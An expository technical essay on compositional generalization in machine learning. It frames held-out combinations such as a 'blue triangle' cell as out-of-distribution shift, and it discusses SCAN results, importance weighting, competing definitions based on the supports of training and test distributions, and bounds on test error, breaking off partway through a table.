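# Compositional generalization as a special case of out-of-distribution generalization: what the framing gains and what it hides

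## Parts, combinations, and the difference between training and test data

Compositional generalization is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of familiar parts. A person who knows the word "twice" and then learns a new verb can combine the two without a separate lesson. Philosophers and linguists have long treated this ability as central to human thought and language. Machine learning researchers usually test a model for it by leaving some combinations out of the training data and then checking the model on those. Many describe such a test as a case of out-of-distribution generalization, the wider problem of how a model performs on data that differ statistically from its training data.

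### A grid with one empty cell

Three colours and three shapes make nine kinds of picture. A model has to output the colour and shape of each picture it receives, for instance "red square". Pictures of one kind differ in size and position, so there can be any number of different red squares. The trainer supplies pictures of eight kinds and holds out the blue triangles.

| | circle | square | triangle |
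|---|---|---|---|
| red | in training | in training | in training |
| green | in training | in training | in training |
| blue | in training | in training | held out |

Examples like this one are common in the literature. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) describes a model that is trained on blue rectangles and green triangles and then tested on blue triangles.

A *part* is a reusable element of an input or task. The grid has six parts, three colours and three shapes. A *combination* is a particular way of putting parts together, so each cell of the grid, which pairs one colour with one shape, is a combination. The training data includes blue circles, blue squares, red triangles and green triangles, but no blue triangles. A model that outputs "blue triangle" for the held-out pictures has generalized compositionally. A purple pentagon would be a different sort of test,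 since neither of its parts occurs in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) states the requirement as three conditions on sets: training and test share no combinations, every part in the test occurs in training, and every rule for joining parts in the test also occurs in training. The last condition holds trivially for the grid, which has a single joining rule (colour word first, then shape word), but it can fail in richer tasks.

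The *training distribution* p gives the probability of each kind of example in training, which is 1/8 for each of the eight training cells and 0 for the blue triangle. The *test distribution* q gives the probabilities in testing, where the blue triangle has probability 1. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs with positive probability, so the support of p is the eight training cells and the support of q is the blue triangle.

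The *joint distribution* records how often parts occur together. A *marginal distribution* records how often each part occurs overall, found by adding up a row or a column. Under p, blue has probability 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, while red and green have 3/8 each. The triangle also has probability 1/4. Every marginal probability is positive, so the gap shows up only in the joint distribution. If colour and shape were independent, blue triangles would make up 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the training pictures, but there are none. *AnyGoal* (2026), a paper on models that predict how a scene changes after an action, defines compositional test cases in general as all pairings of parts that have positive marginal probability, except the pairings that appear in training. In the grid, eight of the nine cells appear in training, which leaves only the blue triangle.

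Definitions differ on what q should contain. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) requires the training and test supports to share no combinations, which on the grid means testing only on blue triangles. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) requires the model to match the true rule on a strictly larger set that includes the training support, here all nine cells. The choice affects the reported score. A model that is right on the eight training cells and wrong on every blue triangle has an accuracy of 0% if the test holds only blue triangles, and about 89% if the test covers the nine cells evenly.

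### Why success on eight cells leaves the ninth open

A *loss* is a number for how bad an answer is; let it be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *risk* of a model f on a distribution is its expected loss on examples from that distribution:

$$R_p(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

With this loss, the risk is the probability of an error. Nobody can compute it directly, because that would take every possible picture. The trainer instead uses the average loss on n training examples, written R̂(f).

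Ordinary learning theory connects the two numbers. It assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one and the same distribution. The average loss on a large random sample then lies close to the risk, with one complication: the learner chose f after looking at the sample, and may have picked a function that suits those examples by luck. A textbook bound allows for this by counting the functions that the learner could have ended up with, the *hypothesis class* H. If H is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ every f in H satisfies

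$$R_p(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million functions in H, 10,000 training pictures and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.03. A model with no training errors then has at most a 3% chance of error on a new picture, provided that picture also comes from p.

This bound does not involve the distribution q. Suppose two models, f and g, are both right on all eight training cells, but f is also right on blue triangles, while g always labels them "blue square". Both models have zero training loss and zero risk under p, but under q the risk of f is 0 and the risk of g is 1. More pictures from p shrink the square root but do not help distinguish f from g, since no picture from p is a blue triangle. *AnyGoal* also observes that predictors which agree throughout the training support may disagree on new combinations.

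Testing on a random held-out fraction of the data, as practitioners usually do, does not help either, because the test pictures also come from p and g gets them all right. A particular network may well learn f, but the reason would lie in its architecture, its training procedure or some further regularity in the task. A guarantee for the ninth cell would need an assumption about one of these.

### From a question about minds to a train-test split

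The question is older than this vocabulary, and its earlier form did not involve a test set. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is, at the psychological level, a network of simple units with weighted connections. It observed that native English speakers who can say that John loves the girl also know how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorized a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other, because any page can be learned without the rest. For real speakers, the ability to produce a sentence comes with the ability to produce related ones, a property Fodor and Pylyshyn called *systematicity*.

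Their explanation was that the two sentences have the same constituents, so anyone who knows the words and grammar of one knows enough to understand the other. They argued that thought is systematic in the same way, so mental representations must also have parts that recur from one thought to the next. In the networks they had in mind, one unit might represent the whole thought that John loves the girl, and a separate unit might represent the thought that the girl loves John. Nothing in the architecture connects these units, so a network could have one without the other.

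A connectionist can answer that it is always possible to build a network with both units. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this reply and argued that a theorist must name a mechanism that makes all minds systematic, not just stipulate that they are. They knew of only one such mechanism, a "Classical" architecture that operates on structured symbols, and they allowed that it might run on a neural network.

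Two qualifications in their argument also apply to the grid. First, systematicity concerns syntax, not vocabulary. A person can know the word "cat" without knowing what a deciduous conifer is, which is why a fair compositional test introduces no new parts. Second, a part must contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms don't meet this condition, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket". Similarly, if blue triangles had an irregular name, no one could infer it from the other eight cells.

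Almost thirty years later, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the question into a reproducible experiment in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their data set, SCAN, is a small artificial language of navigation commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. Thirteen words and a short grammar yield 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent neural networks, which take in a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time.

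When they divided the commands at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. They then divided the commands by content. In the "jump" split, the training data contained "jump" only as a one-word command, along with all the simple and composed commands for the other actions, such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". The test data consisted of the composed commands with "jump". The best network got 1.2% of these right, although "jump" by itself had made up about a tenth of everything presented in training.

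A grid of these commands, with verbs as rows and the contexts in which a verb can appear as columns, is much emptier than the one with the blue triangle. The rows for "walk", "run" and "look" are full, but the row for "jump" has only one filled cell. Lake and Baroni conceded that this set-up might be too opaque, since the networks had hardly any evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They therefore added composed "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of them, accuracy on the rest was 38.3%; with 32, it was 88.4%. A similar test with "turn left" in place of "jump" reached 90.3% without any added commands. LTURN, the action for "turn left", already appears in the correct output for many other commands, such as "walk left". The networks generalized better the more evidence they had, whereas a system that had extracted the rule for "twice" would apply it to any verb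 straight away.

### How current models do

The 1.2% figure comes from recurrent networks in 2017 and doesn't show what models can do now. Results on SCAN today depend heavily on the kind of model and how it is trained. Small Transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) can still fail completely when trained only on SCAN. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports zero accuracy on the "jump" split for two-layer Transformers under every training schedule tried. But the architecture isn't necessarily the cause. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) kept "jump" as the held-out verb and added nonsense verbs that behave like ordinary ones, while holding the amount of training text roughly constant. Their Transformers scored between 0 and 3% with few verbs, but reached 93% in one condition with 90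 extra verbs.

Large language models have already trained on a great deal of other text, and by 2022 a suitable prompt was enough for one to solve nearly all of SCAN. Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a model 8 worked examples of how to break a long command into short ones and 14 of how to translate commands into actions. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an accuracy of 99.7% for this method, against 16% for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for intermediate reasoning without a separate stage for breaking up the command. Fine-tuning a mid-sized language model to produce the action sequence has worked less well. Fu and Liu did this with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, both released in 2024, and got 69 to 79% on the "turn left" split and 12 to 23% on a split whose test commands need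 longer action sequences than any in training.

Outsiders cannot run a strict version of the test on the strongest models, because they do not know what was in the training data. For this reason, *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for testing visual reasoning, includes frontier models only as a reference baseline. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (Wold, Charpentier and Simon, 2025) distinguishes compositional *behaviour* from compositional *generalization*. Compositional behaviour means correct answers on whole inputs whose parts the model also handles correctly, and it can show up on an ordinary benchmark. Compositional generalization is a claim about the relation between test and training data, so testing it requires knowledge of both. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) still calls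 language models unreliable at solving unseen problems by composing familiar ones, even though the same models solve superhuman tasks. Two of the four studies it cites as support are from 2022 and 2023, so the claim is better supported for older models than for the newest.

### The claim under examination

Once compositional generalization is described in terms of training and test sets, it is easy to treat it as a problem of distributions. Li explicitly says that systematic generalization, which Li notes is often called compositional generalization, is out-of-distribution generalization. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, include a change of distribution in their definition, in which the learner meets the necessary components under one distribution and the composed test examples under another. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential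 Robot Tasks* (2026) uses the terms introduced above, with distributions p and q, their supports and a risk for each, and calls the loss of performance between them the "compositional generalization gap". On this view, the blue triangle is one kind of distribution shift among several.

Lake and Baroni granted that the failure on "jump" could be seen as trivially confirming a basic principle, that training and test data should come from the same distribution. But they noted that people can handle test data from a different distribution when it follows rules they have learned. If SCAN is described by its rules, with the verb as a slot that any action can fill, its training and test distributions look much alike. Wold and colleagues argue more generally that whether a problem counts as in-distribution or out-of-distribution depends on which aspects of the distribution one considers. A comparison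 of two distributions may also leave out the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

Treating compositional generalization as one kind of out-of-distribution generalization therefore raises two questions. The practical question is what researchers can measure, predict or guarantee about the ninth cell once they treat it as a shift from p to q. The more philosophical question is what that treatment leaves out when explaining how a model, or a person, gets the blue triangle right.

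## Where unseen combinations sit among distribution shifts

There are different kinds of distribution shift, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into three nested classes, and the blue triangle falls in the innermost.

A test is *out-of-distribution* if the test distribution q differs from the training distribution p in any way. It is *out-of-support* if some set of inputs A can occur in testing but never occurs in training:

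$$q(A) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad p(A) = 0$$

The *out-of-combination* class applies to inputs with two coordinates, such as a colour and a shape. Write p₁ and p₂ for the marginal distributions of the two coordinates in training, and q₁ and q₂ for those in testing. Each coordinate taken singly stays within what training covered, but some of the pairs do not:

$$\operatorname{supp} q_1 \subseteq \operatorname{supp} p_1, \qquad \operatorname{supp} q_2 \subseteq \operatorname{supp} p_2, \qquad \operatorname{supp} q \not\subseteq \operatorname{supp} p$$

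Netanyahu and colleagues actually write that the test pairs "need not be" in the training support, which would also let in a test with no new pair at all. But they call the class a special case of out-of-support, so at least one pair has to be missing from training. On the grid, the classes separate like this:

| Test pictures | Out-of-distribution | Out-of-support | Out-of-combination |
|---|---|---|---|
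| The eight training kinds, equally often | no | no | no |
| The eight training kinds, but half the pictures are red circles | yes | no | no |
| Purple pentagons | yes | yes | no |
| Blue triangles | yes | yes | yes |

The idea is a little older than these names. Li (2021), in *Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization*, defines the compositional case as one in which each part has positive probability in training but the whole has zero probability. Usage still varies. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) treats "compositional" and "out of distribution" as separate categories and reserves the second for tests in which none of the composed transformations occurred in training.

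### What reweighting can repair

For shifts inside the training support there is a standard correction, *importance weighting*. It uses the *density ratio* q(x)/p(x), which is how many times more often an input turns up in testing than in training. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns the test risk into an average over training data:

$$R_q(f) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ell(f(x), y) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x), y)$$

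A trainer who knows the ratios can therefore estimate the test risk, and minimize it, with training pictures alone.

Suppose blue triangles are rare in training but present, making up 1% of the pictures, while the other eight kinds share the remaining 99% equally, at about 12.4% each. In testing, all nine kinds are equally common, at 11.1% each. The density ratio is then 11.1 for a blue triangle and 0.9 for anything else. The earlier model g, which gets everything right except blue triangles, has a training risk of only 1%, so fixing its mistake would barely improve the ordinary training objective. When each example is weighted by its density ratio, the same mistake contributes 0.01 × 11.1, or 11.1%, which equals g's test risk.

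Even without reweighting, the test risk is at most κ times the training risk, where κ is the largest value of the ratio. Netanyahu and colleagues reproduce this folklore result. With κ = 11.1, a training risk below 0.09% keeps the test risk below 1%.

In practice, large ratios cause trouble well before they become infinite. If the test contained only blue triangles, their ratio would be 100 and every other picture would get weight zero, so only about 100 of 10,000 training pictures would be useful. More generally, weighting reduces the error due to the shift but can increase the variance of the result, as *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes. *Mandoline* (2021), a paper on evaluating models under shift, reports an experiment with nearly disjoint supports, in which the few training examples inside the test support receive very high weights. The ratio can be unbounded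 even when the supports match. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and test inputs with density −log x, where the ratio grows without limit near 0. This can't happen on a grid with finitely many cells, because every cell present in training has a positive frequency.

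When the blue triangle is absent, p(x) is zero and the ratio is infinite. There is also no training picture to attach it to. Let the test again cover the nine kinds equally. The eight training kinds each get the weight (1/9)/(1/8) = 8/9, and the test risk splits into

$$R_q(f) = \tfrac{8}{9}\,R_p(f) + \tfrac{1}{9}\,R_{\text{blue triangle}}(f)$$

where the last factor is the risk on blue triangles. Weighted training minimizes only the first term. For g that term is 0, although its test risk is 11.1%. If the test contains nothing but blue triangles, every training picture has weight zero, and the weighted loss is zero for every possible model, including one that answers "red circle" to everything.

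Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove both parts of this in general. If the training support covers the test support, the weighted objective equals the test risk. If it doesn't, the weighted objective leaves out the loss on the uncovered part, so it is always smaller than the test risk, assuming the loss is never exactly zero. They illustrate the second case with red and blue points scattered over four squares, where the training data come only from the two squares on the left. Weighting still works with one arrangement of the colours but fails completely with another.

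Their remedy is to obtain a small labelled sample from the test distribution, pick out the examples that fall outside the training support, and add those directly to the training data. In their illustration, one labelled point per square is enough. This is sensible in an application, but on the grid it means showing the model a labelled blue triangle, so the test is no longer compositional.

### Whether recombination is covariate shift

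Importance weighting is the usual treatment for *covariate shift*, in which inputs change frequency while the rule from input to output stays the same:

$$p(x) \neq q(x), \qquad p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x)$$

Liu and colleagues mention hospitals whose patients differ in age and background, but where the relation between symptoms and disease is the same.

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, classifies recombination as this kind of shift. The argument comes from causal modelling, which treats the process that produces the inputs and the process that turns inputs into outputs as separate mechanisms. Creating a new combination intervenes on the first mechanism, by putting together parts that never appeared together in training, and leaves the second unchanged. For example, blue triangles become common while the naming rule stays the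 same.

The label fits, with two reservations. The first is that p(y | x) has no definite value where p(x) is zero. For blue triangles, the equation above is therefore an assumption about the task that we can't confirm from the training distribution, though it may be possible to confirm it some other way. The second is that the usual remedy for covariate shift, weighting the loss, fails for the same inputs, as shown earlier.

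The other reservation concerns ambiguous inputs. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) instead hold fixed the distribution of pictures given a combination. Blue triangles look the same wherever they occur, and only the frequencies of the combinations change. Suppose blue squares and blue triangles produce a certain kind of blurred picture equally often. Under p, such a picture is certainly a blue square, because there are no blue triangles. Under a q that covers all nine kinds equally, the chance of a blue square is one half. So p(y | x) and q(y | x) differ, and this is not covariate shift in the strict sense. Mahajan and colleagues likewise point out that a classifier that fits the training distribution perfectly gives every unseen combination probability zero, and so cannot be right about the test distribution. Li's framework avoids this difficulty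 by making every component a deterministic function of its inputs.

### Three formal versions of the compositional case

Several papers define the compositional case in terms of supports, and their definitions do not pick out the same tests.

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) uses a condition called *compositional support*, which requires the part in each slot k, on its own, to range over the same values in training and testing (supp pₖ = supp qₖ). In the paper's running example, a model has to draw two small shapes, or sprites, given a list of their properties. Training covers every sprite in each slot, but always with one fixed sprite in the other, and the test covers all pairs.

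Mahajan and colleagues define a *compositional shift* as one where the test includes at least one combination absent from training, every part in the test occurs in training, and each combination looks the same in training and test. Their example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with two attributes, the type of bird and the type of background. Training has waterbirds on water and landbirds on both backgrounds, and the test adds waterbirds on land.

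In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) study sequences of functions, such as "sort" and "filter", applied one after another to a string of letters. Their definition requires that no sequence can occur in both training and test (disjoint supports). It does not require each function to occur in training; they measure that separately, as *module coverage*.

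Carried over to the grid, with training on the usual eight cells, the three definitions give these verdicts:

| Test pictures | Wiedemer and colleagues | Mahajan and colleagues | Pruthi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue triangles only | no | yes | yes |
| All nine kinds | yes | yes | no |
| The eight training kinds | yes | no | no |

The "no" in the top left corner is a technicality. Wiedemer and colleagues formally require training and test to contain the same components, but a test with only blue triangles has one colour and training has three. In prose they say only that the test should contain no new components, which blue triangles satisfy. The "yes" below it matters more, because it shows that compositional support holds even when nothing has shifted. The condition therefore describes what training must cover, not whether the test is new.

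The main disagreement is over whether the test should include combinations seen in training. Mahajan and colleagues allow them, Wiedemer and colleagues include them, and Pruthi and colleagues exclude them. One split that satisfies everyone holds out a diagonal of the grid (red circles, green squares and blue triangles), trains on the other six cells and tests on those three. Training and test then share every colour and shape but no combination. Another solution is to keep the seen combinations in the test but score them separately. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* lets q range over all valid instructions, defines the unseen set as all those not used in training, and reports a success rate for each set and for the total.

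The definitions also differ in whether a new combination is a shift in inputs, labels or tasks. For Wiedemer and colleagues, the combination is the input, and the model must draw it. For Mahajan and colleagues, it is the label, which the model must recognize in a picture. For Pruthi and colleagues, it is an instruction specifying which task to perform, and the strings themselves come from the same distribution in training and testing.

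Li (2025) sets a stricter condition, which applies to each step of a computation. Every input that a component receives in testing must be one that the same component received in training. Consider a task that takes three binary digits, checks whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and then checks whether that result differs from x₃. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs and leaves out 100 and 110, so no training example has x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0. But no component reads x₁ and x₃ together, and in the two held-out cases each component receives only inputs it received in training. Li therefore counts these cases as recombinations. Under this condition, a whole input can be out-of-support as long as the input to every component is in support.

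### A missing cell and a missing row

*Domain generalization*, which had a well-developed literature before many of these definitions appeared, is easy to confuse with compositional generalization. *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with a table whose rows are domains, such as photographs and sketches, and whose columns are classes of object. In domain generalization, the model trains on complete rows and is tested on a new row. In compositional generalization, every row and column has some training data, but some cells have none. A new row is a new part, so domain generalization is out-of-support without being out-of-combination.

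The same data set can test both domain generalization and compositional generalization. DomainNet has 345 object classes in 6 styles, giving 2,070 cells, one for each combination of class and style. Researchers usually train on five styles and test on the sixth. Wang and colleagues instead split the images at random, 80% for training and 20% for evaluation, and found that some cells had no training images because they contained only two images in total. They then fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. Among the cells where CLIP had scored below 30% before fine-tuning, accuracy stayed low where training images were few or absent. They argue that some established domain-generalization benchmarks, including the wildlife photo collection iWildCam, really pose the compositional problem, since no one collects pictures of every species at every camera.

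### Cases near the boundary

A rare combination can be close to absent, as in the DomainNet cells that contain only two images. In the standard use of Waterbirds, all four groups occur in training, though some are much larger than others, so the density ratio is finite and the shift is not compositional. Mahajan and colleagues remove one group entirely, which makes the shift compositional. However, support is defined for the distribution, and the sample a model learns from may miss a rare combination. If one picture in 10,000 is a blue triangle, a training set of 10,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing none. Blue triangles would then count as in support even though the model had never seen one.

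Purple never occurs in training, so purple squares are out-of-support rather than out-of-combination. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* ranks unseen values as hardest, then unseen combinations, then familiar combinations. In its more than 5,000 training runs, no model generalized properly to unseen values on any of the six data sets, while nearly every model was perfect on familiar combinations. Classifying purple as out-of-support assumes that a colour is a single part. If the parts are amounts of red, green and blue light, purple may be a new combination of familiar amounts. Li (2021) argues that people choose such parts partly by how they perceive the world, and uses primary colours as an example.

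Wiedemer and colleagues exclude missing values of a continuous quantity from the compositional case. They call a gap in the middle of the range a problem of interpolation and a gap at either end one of extrapolation. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, to draw circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. Accuracy was 96.8% on radii between the trained values, such as 12.5, and 51.5% on radii outside the range. Both tests are strictly out-of-support, so zero training probability is a poor guide to how hard an input will be.

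The same models had similarly mixed results on new combinations. When Sethi and colleagues trained them on 75% of the combinations of position and size, they drew the right size for 99.7% of the unseen ones. With 25% of the combinations, they did so for 46.3%. When the requested size was itself out of range, they drew it correctly 21.8% of the time, even with the wider training set. For unseen pairings of shape and number of objects, only 10.0% of shapes were correct even at 75% coverage, mostly because the models drew objects that touched.

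An extrapolation problem can also become a recombination problem when its inputs are described differently. Netanyahu and colleagues rewrite a test input as a training input plus a difference. Suppose training covers the numbers 1 to 10 and the test input is 12, which is out-of-support. We can write 12 as 9 plus 3, where 9 is a training input and 3 is the difference between two training inputs, such as 10 and 7. Both parts are familiar and only their combination is new, so the problem is now out-of-combination. Solving it still requires further assumptions.

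**A longer sequence.** Most of the definitions above give every input the same number of slots, so they don't clearly cover a sequence longer than any in training. Pruthi and colleagues get round this by padding all sequences to length seven with a function that leaves the string unchanged. Whether a longer sequence counts as a new combination then depends on where the padding goes. If it always came at the end, training on sequences of three functions would never put a real function in the fourth slot, and a test with six functions would contain a new part for that slot. In their experiments the padding can fall anywhere, so every function can occupy every slot in training, and the longer sequence is a new combination of familiar fillings. Li's condition on components needs no padding, because length doesn't matter as long as no step receives an unfamiliar input.

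In Lake and Baroni's "jump" split, the training set contains "jump" only as a command on its own. If the parts are words, all the test commands are out-of-combination, because each of their words occurs somewhere in training. Pruthi and colleagues also track coverage by position, which in effect treats a word in a particular position as the part. By that definition, "jump twice" is still out-of-combination, because training includes "jump" in first position and, in commands such as "walk twice", "twice" in second. "Walk and jump" is not, because no training command has "jump" in third position. The 1.2% accuracy on this split therefore reflects both new combinations and, for a model that ties words to positions, new parts.

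## Splitting test error into an in-distribution part and a shift part

A model can fail a compositional test because it is poor at the task in general, or because it copes with familiar combinations and breaks down on new ones. Researchers separate the two by adding and subtracting the risk on the training distribution:

$$R_q(f) = \underbrace{R_p(f)}_{\text{in-distribution part}} + \underbrace{R_q(f) - R_p(f)}_{\text{shift part}}$$

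The in-distribution part, R_p(f), is the error on fresh examples of familiar combinations, and the shift part is the test error minus R_p(f). R_p(f) cancels when the two parts are added, so the identity holds for every model and every pair of distributions. Explaining a model's test error still requires measuring both parts and finding out where each comes from.

The in-distribution part is easier to trace. It is the training loss plus the difference between that loss and R_p(f). The square-root bound from ordinary learning theory limits this difference. A high training loss points to a network that is too small, a training run that went badly or noisy labels, while a large difference usually means that the learner had too few examples. None of these causes involves a new combination.

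*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a study of how robot models perform under altered test conditions, uses "compositional generalization gap" to mean the covariance between two kinds of alteration among successful trials, rather than the shift part of test error. A robot that fails nine trials in ten under every condition would have a covariance of zero, so the two numbers are not comparable.

### Averaging over seen and unseen combinations

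A second exact identity sorts the test inputs by whether training covered them. Let U be the set of test inputs outside the training support, and q(U) their total probability in testing. Then

$$R_q(f) = (1 - q(U))\,R_{\text{seen}}(f) + q(U)\,R_{\text{unseen}}(f)$$

where both risks on the right are averages over test inputs, inside and outside the training support respectively. The earlier split of the grid's test risk, with weights 8/9 and 1/9, was an instance of this. Subtracting R_p(f) gives the shift part in more detail:

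$$R_q(f) - R_p(f) = q(U)\,\big(R_{\text{unseen}}(f) - R_{\text{seen}}(f)\big) + \big(R_{\text{seen}}(f) - R_p(f)\big)$$

The last bracket is zero if the seen combinations keep their training proportions. Otherwise it reflects a change in their frequencies inside the support, which importance weighting can correct for.

Because of the factor q(U), the shift part depends on the mix of test inputs, just as accuracy does. If a model has an error rate of 5% on the eight familiar kinds of picture and 50% on blue triangles, its shift part is 5 percentage points when the test covers all nine kinds equally and 45 points when it contains only blue triangles. Reporting the risks R_seen and R_unseen separately avoids this problem.

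### Hard inputs and unfamiliar inputs

The shift part may not be due entirely to the novelty of the combinations, because the subtraction compares the model's performance on two different sets of inputs, and one set may be harder. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets with real-world shifts, gives an example from wheat detection. The training pictures come from Europe and the test pictures from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed wheat heads are harder to detect. A detector might therefore do worse on the test region even if all of its training pictures had come from there.

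*WILDS* addresses this by holding the test set fixed and changing the training set. The ideal comparison is with a model trained entirely on the test distribution, but labelled test data are usually too scarce, so in practice the second model trains on a mixture of the original and test distributions. On the wheat pictures, the mixture-trained model reached an accuracy of 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained only on the original regions. Measured this way, the accuracy lost to the shift is 13.7 points. This could be an underestimate, because the mixture-trained model has to fit both distributions at once.

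The same comparison works for combinations. Let f° be a model trained with blue triangles included. Then

$$R_q(f) - R_p(f) = \big(R_q(f) - R_q(f^\circ)\big) + \big(R_q(f^\circ) - R_p(f)\big)$$

Suppose f gets 5% of the familiar pictures and 30% of the blue triangles wrong, while f° still gets 25% of the blue triangles wrong because many of them are tiny. The shift part is 30 − 5 = 25 points, but only 30 − 25 = 5 of those points come from leaving blue triangles out of training.

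A finer split comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They introduce a shared distribution s, which puts most of its weight on inputs that are common in both training and testing. Their main choice makes s(x) proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Write r_p(x) for the model's expected loss on input x under the training rule for outputs, and r_q(x) for its expected loss under the test rule. The shift part is then exactly

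$$\big(\mathbb{E}_s[r_p] - \mathbb{E}_p[r_p]\big) + \mathbb{E}_s[r_q - r_p] + \big(\mathbb{E}_q[r_q] - \mathbb{E}_s[r_q]\big)$$

Their running example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs. Trained on census data from West Virginia, it is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland.

| Term | When it is large | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| E_s[r_p] − E_p[r_p] | Maryland has more of the people whom the model already found hard to predict in West Virginia | reweight the training data |
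| E_s[r_q − r_p] | similar people have different job prospects in the two states | collect new labels, or more information about each person |
| E_q[r_q] − E_s[r_q] | the model does badly on people who are rare or absent in West Virginia | collect data on those people |

On the grid, with a test that covers all nine kinds equally, s spreads evenly over the eight familiar kinds. If the naming rule stays the same, the first two rows are zero and the whole shift part falls in the last row, as expected. But if the test contains only blue triangles, p(x)q(x) is zero for every input, so there is no shared distribution and the split is undefined. The split is also undefined for any other benchmark whose training and test sets share no combinations.

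Cai and colleagues allow the analyst to describe each input by some feature of it, which can restore the overlap. If the analyst records only the shape, training and test have triangles in common. The model g, which labels every blue triangle "blue square", makes no errors on the training triangles and is wrong on every test triangle. Its entire failure then falls in the middle row, as if the relation between inputs and outputs had changed. So whether the failure is attributed to unfamiliar inputs or to a changed rule depends on how the analyst describes a picture.

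### A bound that depends on the available functions

These splits require labelled test examples, which practitioners often lack. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) asked what can be learned about the test risk from labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs. Their theory covers tasks with two possible answers, so the task on the grid will now be to say whether a picture shows a triangle.

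Their simplest bound adds the L1 distance between the two input distributions to the training risk. (A further term allows for a change in the labelling rule, and is zero here.)

$$R_q(f) \le R_p(f) + \sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

The L1 distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. It is 2 for a test of blue triangles only, which makes the bound useless because no error rate exceeds 1. Ben-David and colleagues object that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it counts every difference between p and q, including those that could never cause the learner to make an error.

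Their main bound therefore uses a divergence that depends on the hypothesis class H, the set of functions that the learner can end up with:

$$R_q(f) \le R_p(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(p,q) + \lambda$$

$$d_{H\Delta H}(p,q) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \Big| \Pr_p[h \ne h'] - \Pr_q[h \ne h'] \Big|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h \in H} \big(R_p(h) + R_q(h)\big)$$

The divergence measures the largest change between training and testing in how often a pair of functions in H gives different answers. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest total error that a single function in H can achieve on the two distributions.

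To prove the bound, let f* be the function with the lowest joint error. On test inputs, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where the two disagree, so R_q(f) is at most R_q(f*) plus the probability under q that they disagree. Replacing q with p changes that probability by at most half the divergence. On training inputs, f and f* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the probability that they disagree is at most R_p(f) + R_p(f*). Since R_p(f*) + R_q(f*) = λ, combining these inequalities gives the bound.

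The divergence is large when H contains two functions that agree on the seen cells and differ on the unseen ones. For example, the functions "triangle" and "triangle, unless it is blue" agree on all the training data but disagree on every blue triangle. The table gives half the divergence, the amount the bound adds to the training risk, for three classes of functions of colour and shape.

| Functions available | Test of blue triangles only | Test of all nine kinds |
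|---|---|---|
| any yes-or-no labelling of the nine cells | 1 | 1/9 |
| a colour score plus a shape score, with "yes" if the total is positive | 1 | 1/9 |
| functions of shape alone | 3/4 | 1/12 |

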